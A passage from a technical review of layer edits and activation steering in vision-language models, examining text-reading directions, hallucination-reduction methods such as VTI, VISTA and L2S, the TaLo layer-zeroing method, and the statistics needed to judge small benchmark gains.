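| Qwen3-VL-4B (36) | 16–20 | 69.6 (layer 18) | 30.8 (layer 30) | 22.0 (layer 4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | 17 | 49.7 (layer 17) | – | – |
| Phi-4-multimodal (32) | 3–9 | 44.3 (layer 8) | 4.0 (layer 1) | 18.0 (layer 10) |
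| InternVL3.5-4B (36) | 2–3 | 75.3 (layer 2) | 69.0 (layer 2) | 29.0 (layer 17) |

On EgoTextVQA, the 4B and 8B Qwen models depend most on the text directions about halfway through the decoder, while Phi-4 depends on them most in the first quarter and InternVL almost at the start. Steinberg and Gal attribute this difference to how image features enter the decoder. Phi-4 and InternVL receive them all before the first decoder layer, whereas Qwen3-VL's DeepStack scheme adds more in the first three layers, which may delay text processing.

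Three Qwen models are weak evidence for that explanation, because any other feature specific to the family could explain the result equally well. Editing layer 26 of 28 reduced the smallest model's reading ability the most, on all three datasets. The extra entry points also had no effect on Qwen3-VL's answers about colour in the recolouring experiments of Du and colleagues, so it is unclear why they would delay the reading of text.

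The directions transferred to new datasets better than the choice of layer did. In the 4B model, directions learned from photographs also reduced reading on the other two datasets, but the most sensitive layer moved from layer 18 to layer 30 on one and layer 4 on the other. Anyone using this method to choose a layer would have to rerun the sweep for each kind of image.

The side effects varied even more. The next table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the edit Steinberg and Gal chose to represent each model.

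| Model | Layers and components removed | CountBench | EmbSpatial | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Layer 12, five | +5.6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Layers 17–19, five | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Layers 17–19, five | +2.9 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Layer 8, three | +4.3 | −13.2 | −12.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Layer 2, one | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |

The paper links the 8B result to layer 17, where reading is most sensitive in that model, but the scores come from editing layers 17, 18 and 19 together. The paper also says the 8B model repeats the 4B pattern, and the layer and the gain in counting do recur. But the same edit raised the RealWorldQA score by a point in the 4B model and lowered it by 14 points in the 8B model. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that larger models separate reading from other visual work more cleanly.

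Results from Steinberg and Gal's own control layers suggest that an edit can separate reading from general vision in InternVL, although they conclude that the two are too tightly bound. Removing five components at layers 19–22 lowered OCR accuracy by 73.2 points, nearly as much as the 76.8-point drop from removing one component at layers 2 and 3. The edit at layers 19–22 also kept the other three benchmark scores within four points of the unedited model's. The sweep had located the layer where a single edit did the most damage to reading, which turned out to be a poor place to remove reading without harming anything else.

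### Vectors taken from a text-only model

Subspace removal can help only if the stream contains something that interferes, but a steering vector can strengthen something the model already represents. Gan and colleagues made such vectors without images, using the text-only language models on which three VLMs were built: Gemma2-2B for PaliGemma2-3B, Gemma2-9B for PaliGemma2-10B, and Llama-3.1-8B for Idefics3-8B.

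For each of four concepts (spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities), they collected 20 sentences, each with one marked word. For spatial relations, the marked word in "The cat is on the table" is "on". They then used three methods to turn the text model's activations into a vector at each layer.

Mean shift subtracts one average from another:

v = (average activation of the marked words) − (average activation of the other words in the same sentences)

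If the marked words averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 2), v would be (2, −1). The second method trains a linear probe to tell marked words from the others and uses the direction perpendicular to the probe's dividing line. With only 20 marked words and thousands of dimensions, almost any probe would separate the two groups perfectly, so Gan and colleagues first used PCA to reduce the activations to ten dimensions.

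The third method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable theme. Gan and colleagues took the features that responded most strongly to the marked words, used the language model o3-mini to discard any that looked unrelated to the concept, and averaged the rest. Fewer than ten features out of 16,000 or 32,000 remained for each concept at each layer.

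In one demonstration, adding the text model's direction for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20 changed the color PaliGemma2-10B reported for a yellow-orange square. As the strength increased, the model's most likely answer became orange at about 50 and red beyond 75. A direction learned from words alone can therefore change what the model reports about a picture.

To improve accuracy, they had to choose a layer, a strength and a set of tokens. They first narrowed down the layers by blocking attention to the image tokens after each layer in turn and measuring how much performance fell. This left 16 candidates per model: layers 5–20 for PaliGemma2-3B and Idefics3, and 15–30 for PaliGemma2-10B. They tried six strengths at each layer, tested all 96 combinations on 500 to 600 labelled questions from CV-Bench, and kept the most accurate. This choice of layer depends far less on chance than the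 choice in TaLo, where the probing sets had at most 20 examples before any ties. For PaliGemma2-3B on spatial relations, the most accurate combination was layer 5 at strength 1.0, the lowest layer and highest strength they tried, so a better setting may lie outside the range they tested.

The table gives mean-shift results on 150 separate test questions per task. The prompting column shows a baseline that adds the best of 30 instructions, such as a reminder to attend to relative positions.

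| Task and model | Unsteered | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations, PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 | −2.0 |
| Spatial relations, PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| Spatial relations, Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +2.0 |
| Counting, PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Counting, PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
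| Counting, Idefics3-8B | 59.3 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

The largest gain on spatial relations was 7.3 points, or 11 more correct answers. The paper's abstract also attributes a gain of up to 3.3 points on counting, or five more correct answers, to mean shift. That gain actually came from the sparse-autoencoder vector in PaliGemma2-3B, and the largest counting gain from mean shift was 2.7 points. The 7.3 and 3.3 figures are each the best result among several token positions on the test questions, which inflates them a little.

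The spatial results are more convincing because they recur in all three models. Steering the question's tokens helped more than steering the image's tokens. This fits the patching experiments of Salazar and colleagues, where Qwen3-VL-4B had already moved spatial information into the question's tokens by the time it answered.

Gan and colleagues ran a stricter test on five other datasets, keeping the layer and strength from CV-Bench and using 25 or 50 labelled examples from each new dataset only to decide which tokens to steer. The questions in What'sUp are about the positions of household objects, those in BLINK are about which of two boxes fits an object better, and those in CLEVR and Super-CLEVR are about counting in computer-generated scenes. The table shows the average change over the three models.

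| Dataset | Prompting | Sparse autoencoder | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | +0.2 | +7.5 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| What'sUp-B | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| BLINK object localisation | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | +2.7 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +4.3 |

Mean shift gained 7.6 points on average, but CLEVR accounts for about half of that, and the average without it is 4.6. On CLEVR, Idefics3 rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. That gain is far too large to be noise (95% interval 29 to 39 points), but it may not reflect better counting. The unsteered model scored 66.5% on Super-CLEVR, which is meant to be harder, so something other than the difficulty of counting was probably lowering its CLEVR score. On What'sUp-A, mean shift clearly helped both PaliGemma2 models but did not help Idefics3.

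It is also uncertain how much the concept behind the vector matters. On CV-Bench, the vector for attributes also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about spatial relations. Gan and colleagues think that better recognition of attributes may help the model find the relevant objects. The improvement could also be a more general effect of pushing the activations, which their comparison with prompting can't rule out. A random direction of the same length would have been a more informative baseline.

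### Steering every layer to reduce hallucination

Much of the work on steering VLMs aims instead to stop captions from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. Two of the best-known methods, VTI and VISTA, add vectors at every layer, so they don't involve choosing a layer.

Liu, Ye and Zou (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, introduced VTI (visual and textual intervention), which uses two sets of fixed directions. They found that when they added mild noise to a picture, most of the image encoder's features hardly moved but about 15% varied a great deal, and that averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination. Running the encoder many times for each question would be slow, so they computed the visual directions from 50 example images. They hid random patches of these images, recorded how averaging shifted the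 features, and used PCA to extract the main direction of that shift.

The textual set pairs correct captions of the same 50 images with versions a GPT model wrote with hallucinated details. The direction runs from the hallucinated caption's activations to the correct caption's. VTI adds the visual directions at every layer of the encoder and the textual ones at every layer of the decoder. On LLaVA-1.5, each part worked alone, and the two worked better together. Recall is the share of objects in the picture that the captions mention.

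| Where VTI adds a direction | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Recall | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
| Image encoder | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| Decoder | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| Both | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |

The captions became about 8% shorter but mentioned slightly more of the objects that were in the images, so VTI did not reduce hallucination simply by shortening them. Liu, Ye and Zou call the method task-agnostic because the directions stay the same across tasks, but they set the strengths to 0.2 for the encoder and 0.4 for the decoder on captions, and to 0.9 for both on the other benchmarks.

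VTI's effect on yes/no questions is less settled. Liu, Ye and Zou report that it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 86.5%. In their later comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured a gain of half a point. That difference is larger than most gains claimed for single-layer edits.

VISTA computes a new vector for every picture. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Life of Tokens* that as LLaVA-1.5 writes a caption, words for objects in the picture gradually fall in the model's ranking of candidate words, while hallucinated ones rise. To counteract this, VISTA runs the prompt once with the image and once without it. At each layer, it subtracts the last token's activation without the image from its activation with the image to get a vector v. At every step of generation, it adds λv to the layer's activation h, where λ sets the strength of the edit, and rescales the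 sum to the original length of h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and λv = (5, 2), the sum is (8, 6), which has length 10. Rescaling it to length 5 gives (4, 3). The edit changes the activation's direction without making it longer, which helps keep 32 successive additions from overwhelming the residual stream.

VISTA also mixes scores from the five layers before the last into the choice of each word, so its results do not show the effect of steering alone. With the model always taking the highest-scoring word, the full method reduced CHAIR_s from 46.4 to 20.4 on LLaVA-1.5, from 35.2 to 19.8 on MiniGPT-4, from 56.8 to 31.4 on Shikra and from 38.0 to 27.4 on InstructBLIP. Li and colleagues chose the strengths on 100 separate images. They found that making the edit too strong lowered the captions' F1 score, which combines recall with the share of mentioned objects that are real.

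On POPE, VISTA cuts the edit strength λ from as much as 0.17 to 0.01, on the grounds that a one-word answer leaves no time for visual information to fade. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by 1.4 points. VISTA's large effect on captions and small effect on yes/no answers therefore come from edits of very different strength.

Neither method shows which layers are responsible for its gains, and their strengths are not comparable with those of single-layer edits. If the decoder passed each addition on unchanged and the directions were the same, adding a vector at strength 0.4 in each of 32 layers would add up to a strength of 12.8 by the last layer. A strength that is safe in one layer can therefore be far too strong when applied in every layer.

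### A direction for each input

Adding a fixed direction applies the same correction to every input. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Steer* that this fails for hallucination, because the object a model might wrongly report differs from picture to picture and the corrections cancel out when averaged. They tested the idea by steering at a single decoder layer. For each question, they ran the model once with the correct answer added to the prompt and once with the wrong one, and used the difference between the two activations as the steering vector.

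This version, P2S, requires knowing the answer, so it serves only as an upper bound. The practical version, L2S, trains a small two-layer network to predict the vector from the model's activation at the end of the question. It then adds the predicted vector at layer 14 to every token the model generates. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on three sets of POPE questions.

| POPE questions | Unsteered | Prompting | Random direction | Average direction | L2S | P2S (knows the answer) |
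|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 82.7 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 89.3 |
| Popular objects | 80.4 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 88.6 |
| Adversarial objects | 76.8 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 82.6 |

L2S beat the average direction on all three sets, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, although an added instruction did better on popular objects. The accompanying F1 scores add no information because each equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is the accuracy. On captions, L2S lowered both CHAIR measures by about one point, far less than VTI or VISTA did in their own tests.

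The random direction had almost no effect here, but it had a larger effect in another experiment in the same paper. When Parekh and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5 away from harmful answers, L2S lowered the average share of responses that a safety model judged unsafe from 27.6% to 8.2%. A random direction of similar length lowered it to 18.3%, almost half as large a drop, with some loss of quality. Steering results are hard to interpret without this control because any large edit can disrupt a behaviour.

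A method can also adapt to the input without training a network. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped labelled questions into four clusters by meaning and computed a direction for each cluster from the difference between right and wrong answers. For each new question, the method adds the nearest cluster's direction to selected attention heads, along with a fixed direction meant to strengthen the model's use of the image.

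On POPE questions about COCO photographs, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.8%, compared with 86.5% for VTI. On Qwen-VL it reached 87.6%, compared with 85.2% for VTI. The advantage over VTI's fixed direction is only 0.3 points on LLaVA-1.5 but 2.4 points on Qwen-VL, and the methods differ in too many ways to attribute it to the retrieval. POPE is also an odd test of adapting to the question, because its questions differ only in the object they name.

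### Where a method stops being training-free

Mean shift, VTI, VISTA and the cluster method compute their directions by subtraction and PCA, without gradient descent. Gan and colleagues' probe and sparse-autoencoder vectors both depend on training outside the VLM. Other researchers did the autoencoder training, which took considerable compute.

L2S goes further and fits a network to the task by gradient descent. Parekh and colleagues used 70% of the POPE questions for training and another 10% for validation, so L2S was developed on thousands of labelled questions from the same benchmark on which it was compared with an untrained prompt. The method in *Steer Where It Matters* also requires a little training, to calibrate how it adjusts the edit's strength at each generated word according to how much the image matters there.

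Optimising the vector is also a form of training, even with one example. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, start from a random vector and use gradient descent to make a good caption of one picture more likely and a hallucinated one less likely. They choose a picture that the model sometimes describes correctly and sometimes doesn't, then add the resulting vector to the image tokens of every new input. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_s fell from 53.0 to 28.8 and recall from 81.0 to 77.3. Vectors optimised on ten randomly chosen examples reduced hallucination about as much, but recall averaged only 67.4.

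Shi and colleagues also found that the right layer depends on the strength. With a strength below 1, adding the vector reduced hallucination at every layer they tried. Above 1, it worked well in layers 1–5, had little effect after layer 25, and made hallucination worse in layers 10–22. Testing the layers only at low strength would not have revealed the problem in those middle layers, which is a reason to search over layer and strength together.

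## Measuring the gain on data not used to choose the layer

An edit should be judged by its gain on questions that were not used to choose the layer. Liu and colleagues measured TaLo this way, but their results still depend heavily on which tasks they report and on the small number of questions in some of those tasks.

### What a fair test needs

The researcher should use the probing set only to choose the layer and the test set only to score the result. The edited and unedited models need the same test questions, prompts and rule for extracting answers from the output, because a difference in any of these can look like an effect of the edit. The researcher should also report every task tried, compare the two models question by question, and give any rival method the same labelled examples.

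TaLo meets several of these conditions. Liu and colleagues drew the probing examples from a pool separate from the test questions. They ran both versions of each model through VLMEvalKit, a standard evaluation program, and scored them by accuracy alone. Song and Yoo also kept selection separate from testing, by fixing SAGE's layer before running any benchmark.

The MMStar results leave a small doubt about whether the test questions were kept separate from those used to choose the layer. The mathematics task has 250 questions, and with ten probing examples the reported scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 240, which leaves only ten questions for choosing the layer. TaLo's tie-breaking rule can require several more. If a tie occurred on this task, the extra examples must have come from the test questions.

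### TaLo's results on ten tasks

Liu and colleagues tested an 8B version of LLaVA-Next and a 2B version of Qwen2-VL on two tasks from each of five benchmarks. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 10, 15 and 20 probing examples.

| Task | LLaVA, 10 | LLaVA, 15 | LLaVA, 20 | Qwen-VL, 10 | Qwen-VL, 15 | Qwen-VL, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MMStar) | +2.5 | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −1.2 |
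| Instance reasoning (MMStar) | +4.2 | +4.3 | +4.3 | −1.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Physical property reasoning (MMBench) | +7.8 | +3.8 | +4.8 | +8.5 | +1.2 | +4.8 |
| Image emotion (MMBench) | +0.6 | +0.7 | −1.5 | +1.3 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Technology and engineering (MMMU) | +1.1 | +8.3 | −3.6 | +0.6 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Health and medicine (MMMU) | +5.1 | +5.9 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Physical Geography (ScienceQA) | +6.9 | +10.4 | +3.5 | 0.0 | +3.5 | 0.0 |
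| Maps (ScienceQA) | +2.4 | +7.1 | +9.5 | +2.4 | +16.6 | 0.0 |
| Visual reasoning (SEED-Bench) | +1.3 | +1.1 | +2.0 | −1.5 | −2.6 | −0.8 |
| Text understanding (SEED-Bench) | +7.2 | +9.0 | +5.4 | +8.9 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | +3.91 | +5.36 | +2.74 | +1.67 | +1.39 | −0.34 |

The abstract says TaLo consistently improves performance. That fits LLaVA, which improved in 27 of its 30 results and got worse in two, but Qwen-VL improved in 12, got worse in 13 and stayed the same in five.

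Qwen-VL's positive averages come from very few tasks. With 15 examples, Maps alone adds 1.66 points to the average, and the other nine tasks average −0.3. With ten examples, the gains on physical property reasoning and text understanding account for the whole improvement, and the other eight tasks average −0.1.

Across eight tasks, a larger model, InternVL2-26B, gained an average of 3.16 points with ten examples and 2.43 with fifteen. Only one of these tasks (Physical Geography) is among the ten above. Nine of the 16 results were gains, two were losses and five showed no change.

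LLaVA's average peaked at 15 probing examples, while Qwen-VL's fell as the probing set grew. On further tasks that Liu and colleagues report in the supplement, both models did best with 20 examples: LLaVA gained 6.7 points on average over seven tasks and Qwen-VL 6.5 over nine. If TaLo finds layers that really interfere, more examples should help it find them more reliably. Because the trends are inconsistent, the differences between probing-set sizes are probably mostly noise.

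### How the choice of tasks affects the averages

Liu and colleagues say they concentrated on tasks where the unedited model did poorly, rather than trying to cover whole benchmarks. They considered TaLo inapplicable where zeroing any layer lowered the score. They present the results as a proof of concept, not as evidence of a universal gain. This design is reasonable for showing that the effect can occur. But users cannot predict the gain on a new task from an average over tasks selected because they seemed to have an interfering layer.

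The paper's supplementary results give some idea of the difference. The main table includes only two of MMStar's six tasks, the two with the largest gains in the earlier comparison of edits. In that comparison, zeroing gained an average of only 0.32 points across all six tasks. The two MMBench tasks in the main table gained an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all eight MMBench tasks with published ten-example results for LLaVA was −0.15 points.

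Selecting tasks by their gains can also bias a test, even when no test question is used to choose the layer. Suppose that zeroing one layer happens to add eight correct answers across a task's 250 questions, with no real effect behind it. A researcher who sees that gain in a full sweep keeps the task, then sets aside ten questions for probing. Nearly all of the eight lucky answers remain among the other 240. If TaLo then picks the same layer, the test will reproduce the lucky gain, because the test questions were part of the sweep that led the researcher to keep the task.

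Liu and colleagues apparently ran their sweeps on the full tasks, so this could have happened. They could have prevented it by selecting the tasks on one half of the questions and reporting results only on the other half, or by naming the tasks before running any sweep.

When a model scores below chance on a task, an edit could raise accuracy merely by making the answers more random. LLaVA's unedited score on Maps, for example, was between 14% and 17%, whereas random guessing among four options would score 25%.

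### How many questions the largest gains represent

The gain that Liu and colleagues highlight in their abstract is Qwen-VL's on Maps, where zeroing one layer raised accuracy by 16.6 points to 45.2%. They report only percentages, but the number of questions can be inferred from them. All six edited scores on Maps in the main results match whole numbers of correct answers out of 42, and no smaller test size fits them all. On that inference:

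19/42 = 45.2%

12/42 = 28.6%

The headline gain is then seven more correct answers. Similarly, LLaVA's 10.4-point gain on Physical Geography is consistent with a test of 29 questions, with 9 correct answers before the edit and 12 after.

Some gains in the supplement are even larger but come from just as few questions. LLaVA gained 20 points on the geography of the Americas, which is consistent with four more correct answers out of 20. Qwen-VL gained 17.6 points on force and motion, which is consistent with three more out of 17.

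Unedited Qwen-VL's score on Maps varied between experiments. Subtracting each gain from the edited score gives 12 correct answers in the ten- and fifteen-example experiments but only seven in the twenty-example one. InternVL's unedited score on another task, persuasive strategies, was 50% in one experiment and 25% in the other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that baselines vary when samples are small, and ask readers to focus on the improvement over the base model. They do not explain why the baselines varied, but they may have drawn different test questions each time.

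Either way, five answers on Maps changed without any edit, compared with seven in the headline result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true effect is zero, to find out how large a difference noise can produce. For a layer edit, the equivalent is to run the unedited model twice under the conditions of the real test.

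### Comparing the two models question by question

The exact McNemar test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) sets out for two language models, is a two-sided form of the sign test described for layer sweeps. It uses two counts:

b = questions that only the edited model gets right

c = questions that only the unedited model gets right

The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. When b is larger than c, it is

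p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

For seven gains and no losses, this gives 2 × 1/2⁷ = 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But a net gain of seven answers does not have to mean that the edit lost none. It could have gained ten and lost three:

p = 2 × (286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 0.092

The figures in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11, 12 and 13 heads in 13 tosses. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but the evidence is much weaker in the second.

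The exact test tends to give p-values that are too large when counts are small. For a single comparison on 15 to 100 questions, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For the size of the difference, it recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to each of b and c and two to the number of questions, then applies the usual error-bar formula. The table applies these methods to splits that would produce the two highlighted gains.

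| Task | Gained | Lost | Exact p | Mid-p | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 7 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.008 | +3 to +28 |
| Maps | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.021 | +2 to +30 |
| Maps | 9 | 2 | 0.065 | 0.039 | +1 to +31 |
| Maps | 10 | 3 | 0.092 | 0.057 | −1 to +33 |
| Physical Geography | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −4 to +23 |

Liu and colleagues do not report how many answers each edit gained and lost, so readers cannot tell which row for Maps is correct. The gain on Physical Geography fails the test even in the best case, where the edit loses no answers, because the exact test then requires at least six gains for a p-value below 0.05.

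Larger tasks offer somewhat better evidence. On MMStar's instance reasoning, LLaVA's scores imply a net gain of ten correct answers in each of three experiments with different probing-set sizes, on tests of 230 to 240 questions. If the edit corrected 15 answers and made five wrong, the p-value is 0.041. If it corrected 16 and made six wrong, the p-value is 0.052. The gain is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if the edit changed the correctness of no more than about 20 answers. The three experiments share most of their test questions, so they are not independent confirmations.

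For comparison, *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) uses the exact test on text-only models, with up to thousands of questions per benchmark. On one benchmark of 1,150 questions, a 2.1-point improvement over the older method was not significant, but a 2.6-point one was. That test was also more lenient than the one above because it was used to detect only improvements.

Even a significant result can depend on very few answers. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes this warning with its own McNemar tests and reports the two counts behind each p-value. Reporting them takes almost no effort and would settle the question about Maps.

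### Correcting for many tests

Each p-value in the table is calculated as if the researchers had examined only that result. The gain on Maps with 15 examples is the largest of 60 in the main table, or of 76 including InternVL. Even if none of the edits helped, a few of that many tests could give p-values below 0.05 by chance. This problem is separate from the chance gains during the sweep, because it would arise even if the researchers had chosen every layer at random.

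Holm's procedure is a common correction for multiple tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the smallest must be at or below 0.05/m, the next at or below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. That result and all the remaining ones count as not significant. For three tests with p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The first result passes and the second fails, so the third is not significant either, although it is below its own threshold.

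For TaLo's 76 results, the first threshold is 0.05/76, or about 0.0007. Even the most favourable split on Maps has a p-value of 0.016, more than 20 times that threshold. To pass, a result would need at least 12 gains, even with no losses. Many of the tasks have too few questions to make that likely, even if the edit works.

*evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison made, not just those a researcher might prefer to report. For TaLo, that would include the supplement's tasks and any unpublished ones. Holm's correction can be too strict when results are strongly related, as they are when three experiments use the same test questions. Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for correlated tests with at least 30 questions because it accounts for the correlation.

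Researchers can avoid much of the penalty by planning a single main test. They could fix the list of tasks, choose a layer for each, then combine all the gained and lost answers in one McNemar test. This would test whether TaLo helps across those tasks, which is closer to the claim in the abstract than any result on Maps. Separate tests for each task could then show which tasks the gain came from.

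### Fine-tuning and merging

A user with ten labelled examples could also use them to train the model. Liu and colleagues therefore compared TaLo with two light forms of fine-tuning on the same examples, LoRA and orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), which learns rotations of the existing weight matrices. They also tried model merging, mixing the weights of LLaVA's language model with those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text-only model trained for reasoning. The table gives averages over the three sizes of probing set on two MMStar tasks.

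| Method | Mathematics (%) | Time (seconds) | Instance reasoning (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.50 | – | 54.04 | – |
| Merging | 32.26 | – | 52.90 | – |
| LoRA | 32.15 | 258 | 55.60 | 299 |
| OFT | 32.07 | 2,191 | 56.04 | 2,486 |
| TaLo | 33.34 | 210 | 58.30 | 201 |

TaLo had the highest average on both tasks. It was slightly faster than LoRA and more than ten times as fast as OFT. According to the paper's text, fine-tuning on so few examples often fails to beat the unedited model, but LoRA and OFT beat it in all six of their comparisons.

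In mathematics with 20 examples, the scores correspond to 78 correct answers out of 230 for TaLo and 76 each for LoRA and OFT. A McNemar test could not distinguish a net difference of two answers from chance. In instance reasoning, TaLo led LoRA by six or seven answers and OFT by four to seven. These leads would be significant only if TaLo missed almost none of the questions that the other method got right.

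LoRA's deficit in mathematics also shrank, from 1.7 points with ten examples to 0.9 with twenty, although there was no such trend in instance reasoning. Liu and colleagues claim an advantage for their method only when labelled data are very scarce, and say that fine-tuning may well be stronger when data are plentiful.

The comparison with merging is less certain. The merged model's mathematics scores don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on the 240, 235 and 230 test questions used for TaLo, but they do on tests of 210, 190 and 170 questions. In a different experiment, TaLo scored 31.0% on a 210-question version of the first task. If the merged model answered the same 210 questions, it got 68 right and TaLo got 65, so the merged model did better, the reverse of the order in the table.

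It is also unclear whether TaLo and fine-tuning had the same amount of training data. TaLo may use extra examples to break ties, which would give it more data than the fine-tuned models had. Liu and colleagues kept the version of each fine-tuned model with the best validation score, but they don't specify which questions they used for validation. If these were additional examples, fine-tuning had more data than TaLo, and if they were the test questions, the fine-tuned models' scores are too high.

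The comparison also leaves out putting the ten labelled examples in the prompt, which is the simplest way to use them. This needs no search or training, although the extra images would make every later question slower to process.

### Error bars and the size of the test

Researchers can report uncertainty without relying on a significance threshold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving each score's standard error (its typical random error) and the number of questions. For two models tested on the same questions, he recommends calculating the error from the difference on each question:

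SE = √(Var(s_A − s_B) / n)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a question, and n is the number of questions. In the ten-example experiment on mathematics, LLaVA's correct answers rose from 73 to 79 out of 240, a gain of 2.5 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 4.2 points. If the edit corrected 15 wrong answers and made nine right answers wrong, the paired formula would give a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.5 to +6.5 points, which still includes zero.

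These intervals assume that random errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the usual interval has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, or the Wilson interval for a single score. They also argue that a large benchmark does not solve the problem if researchers report its sub-tasks separately, as Liu and colleagues do.

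The bootstrap does not fix this either. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow on small tests, and Arawjo found the same for paired right-or-wrong answers, even with 100 questions. For these comparisons, he found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. His software reports no statistics below 15 questions.

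Questions that share material provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. If several questions in a geography test use the same map, for example, a model that misreads it may get them all wrong. Miller found that standard errors on one reading test were three times larger after allowing for groups of related questions. The McNemar test assumes that questions are independent, so it would also overstate the evidence when they are grouped.

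*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Qwen-VL's seven extra answers on Maps show how the edit performed on those 42 questions in that run. It is much less certain that the edit would help with other questions about maps, which is what a user needs to know. A separate NIST draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores, according to the trade outlet Executive Gov.

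Researchers can also calculate in advance how many questions they need. In an example from Miller, comparing two models takes 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. If an edit instead switches one answer in ten from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the same formula gives about 860 questions for a three-point gain. With the 240 questions in an MMStar test, the true gain would have to be about 5.6 points for the same chance of detection, which is more than TaLo achieved on any MMStar task.

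## Telling better answers from a biased or broken model

An edit can produce a statistically significant gain without making the model any better at recognizing what is in an image. If a model answers "yes" too often, an edit that makes it answer "no" more often will raise its score on yes/no questions, whatever the images show. An edit that shortens captions gives the model fewer chances to mention objects that aren't in the image. An edit can even raise the score when the model's answers no longer depend on its input, if most of the correct answers on the test are "no".

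The experiments of Hegde and colleagues include examples of all of these. Their main test case, VILA-U, turns each image into codes from a fixed codebook. It answers "yes" to 81% of POPE questions, although "yes" is correct for only half of them.

### Which edits raise VILA-U's score

Hegde and colleagues zeroed VILA-U's attention output one layer at a time, with layers numbered from 0. At layer 0, they also multiplied the output by a fraction. The unedited model answers 61.9% of 3,000 POPE questions correctly.

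| Edit | Change in POPE accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, output × 0.75 | +8.67 |
| Layer 0, output × 0.50 | +8.17 |
| Layer 0, output × 0.25 | +12.30 |
| Layer 0, zeroed | +4.23 |
| Layer 1, zeroed | +11.60 |
| Layer 2, zeroed | −10.67 |
| Layer 4, zeroed | −4.47 |
| Layers 8 and 16, zeroed | No effect |

They argue that general damage to the network would not help at two layers and hurt at the next ones tested. That is reasonable, but a change of bias could produce the same pattern. In a model that answers "yes" too often, an edit that pushes towards "no" raises the score and one that pushes towards "yes" lowers it. Zeroing layer 2 leaves accuracy at 51.2%, hardly more than the 50% a model would get by always giving the same answer.

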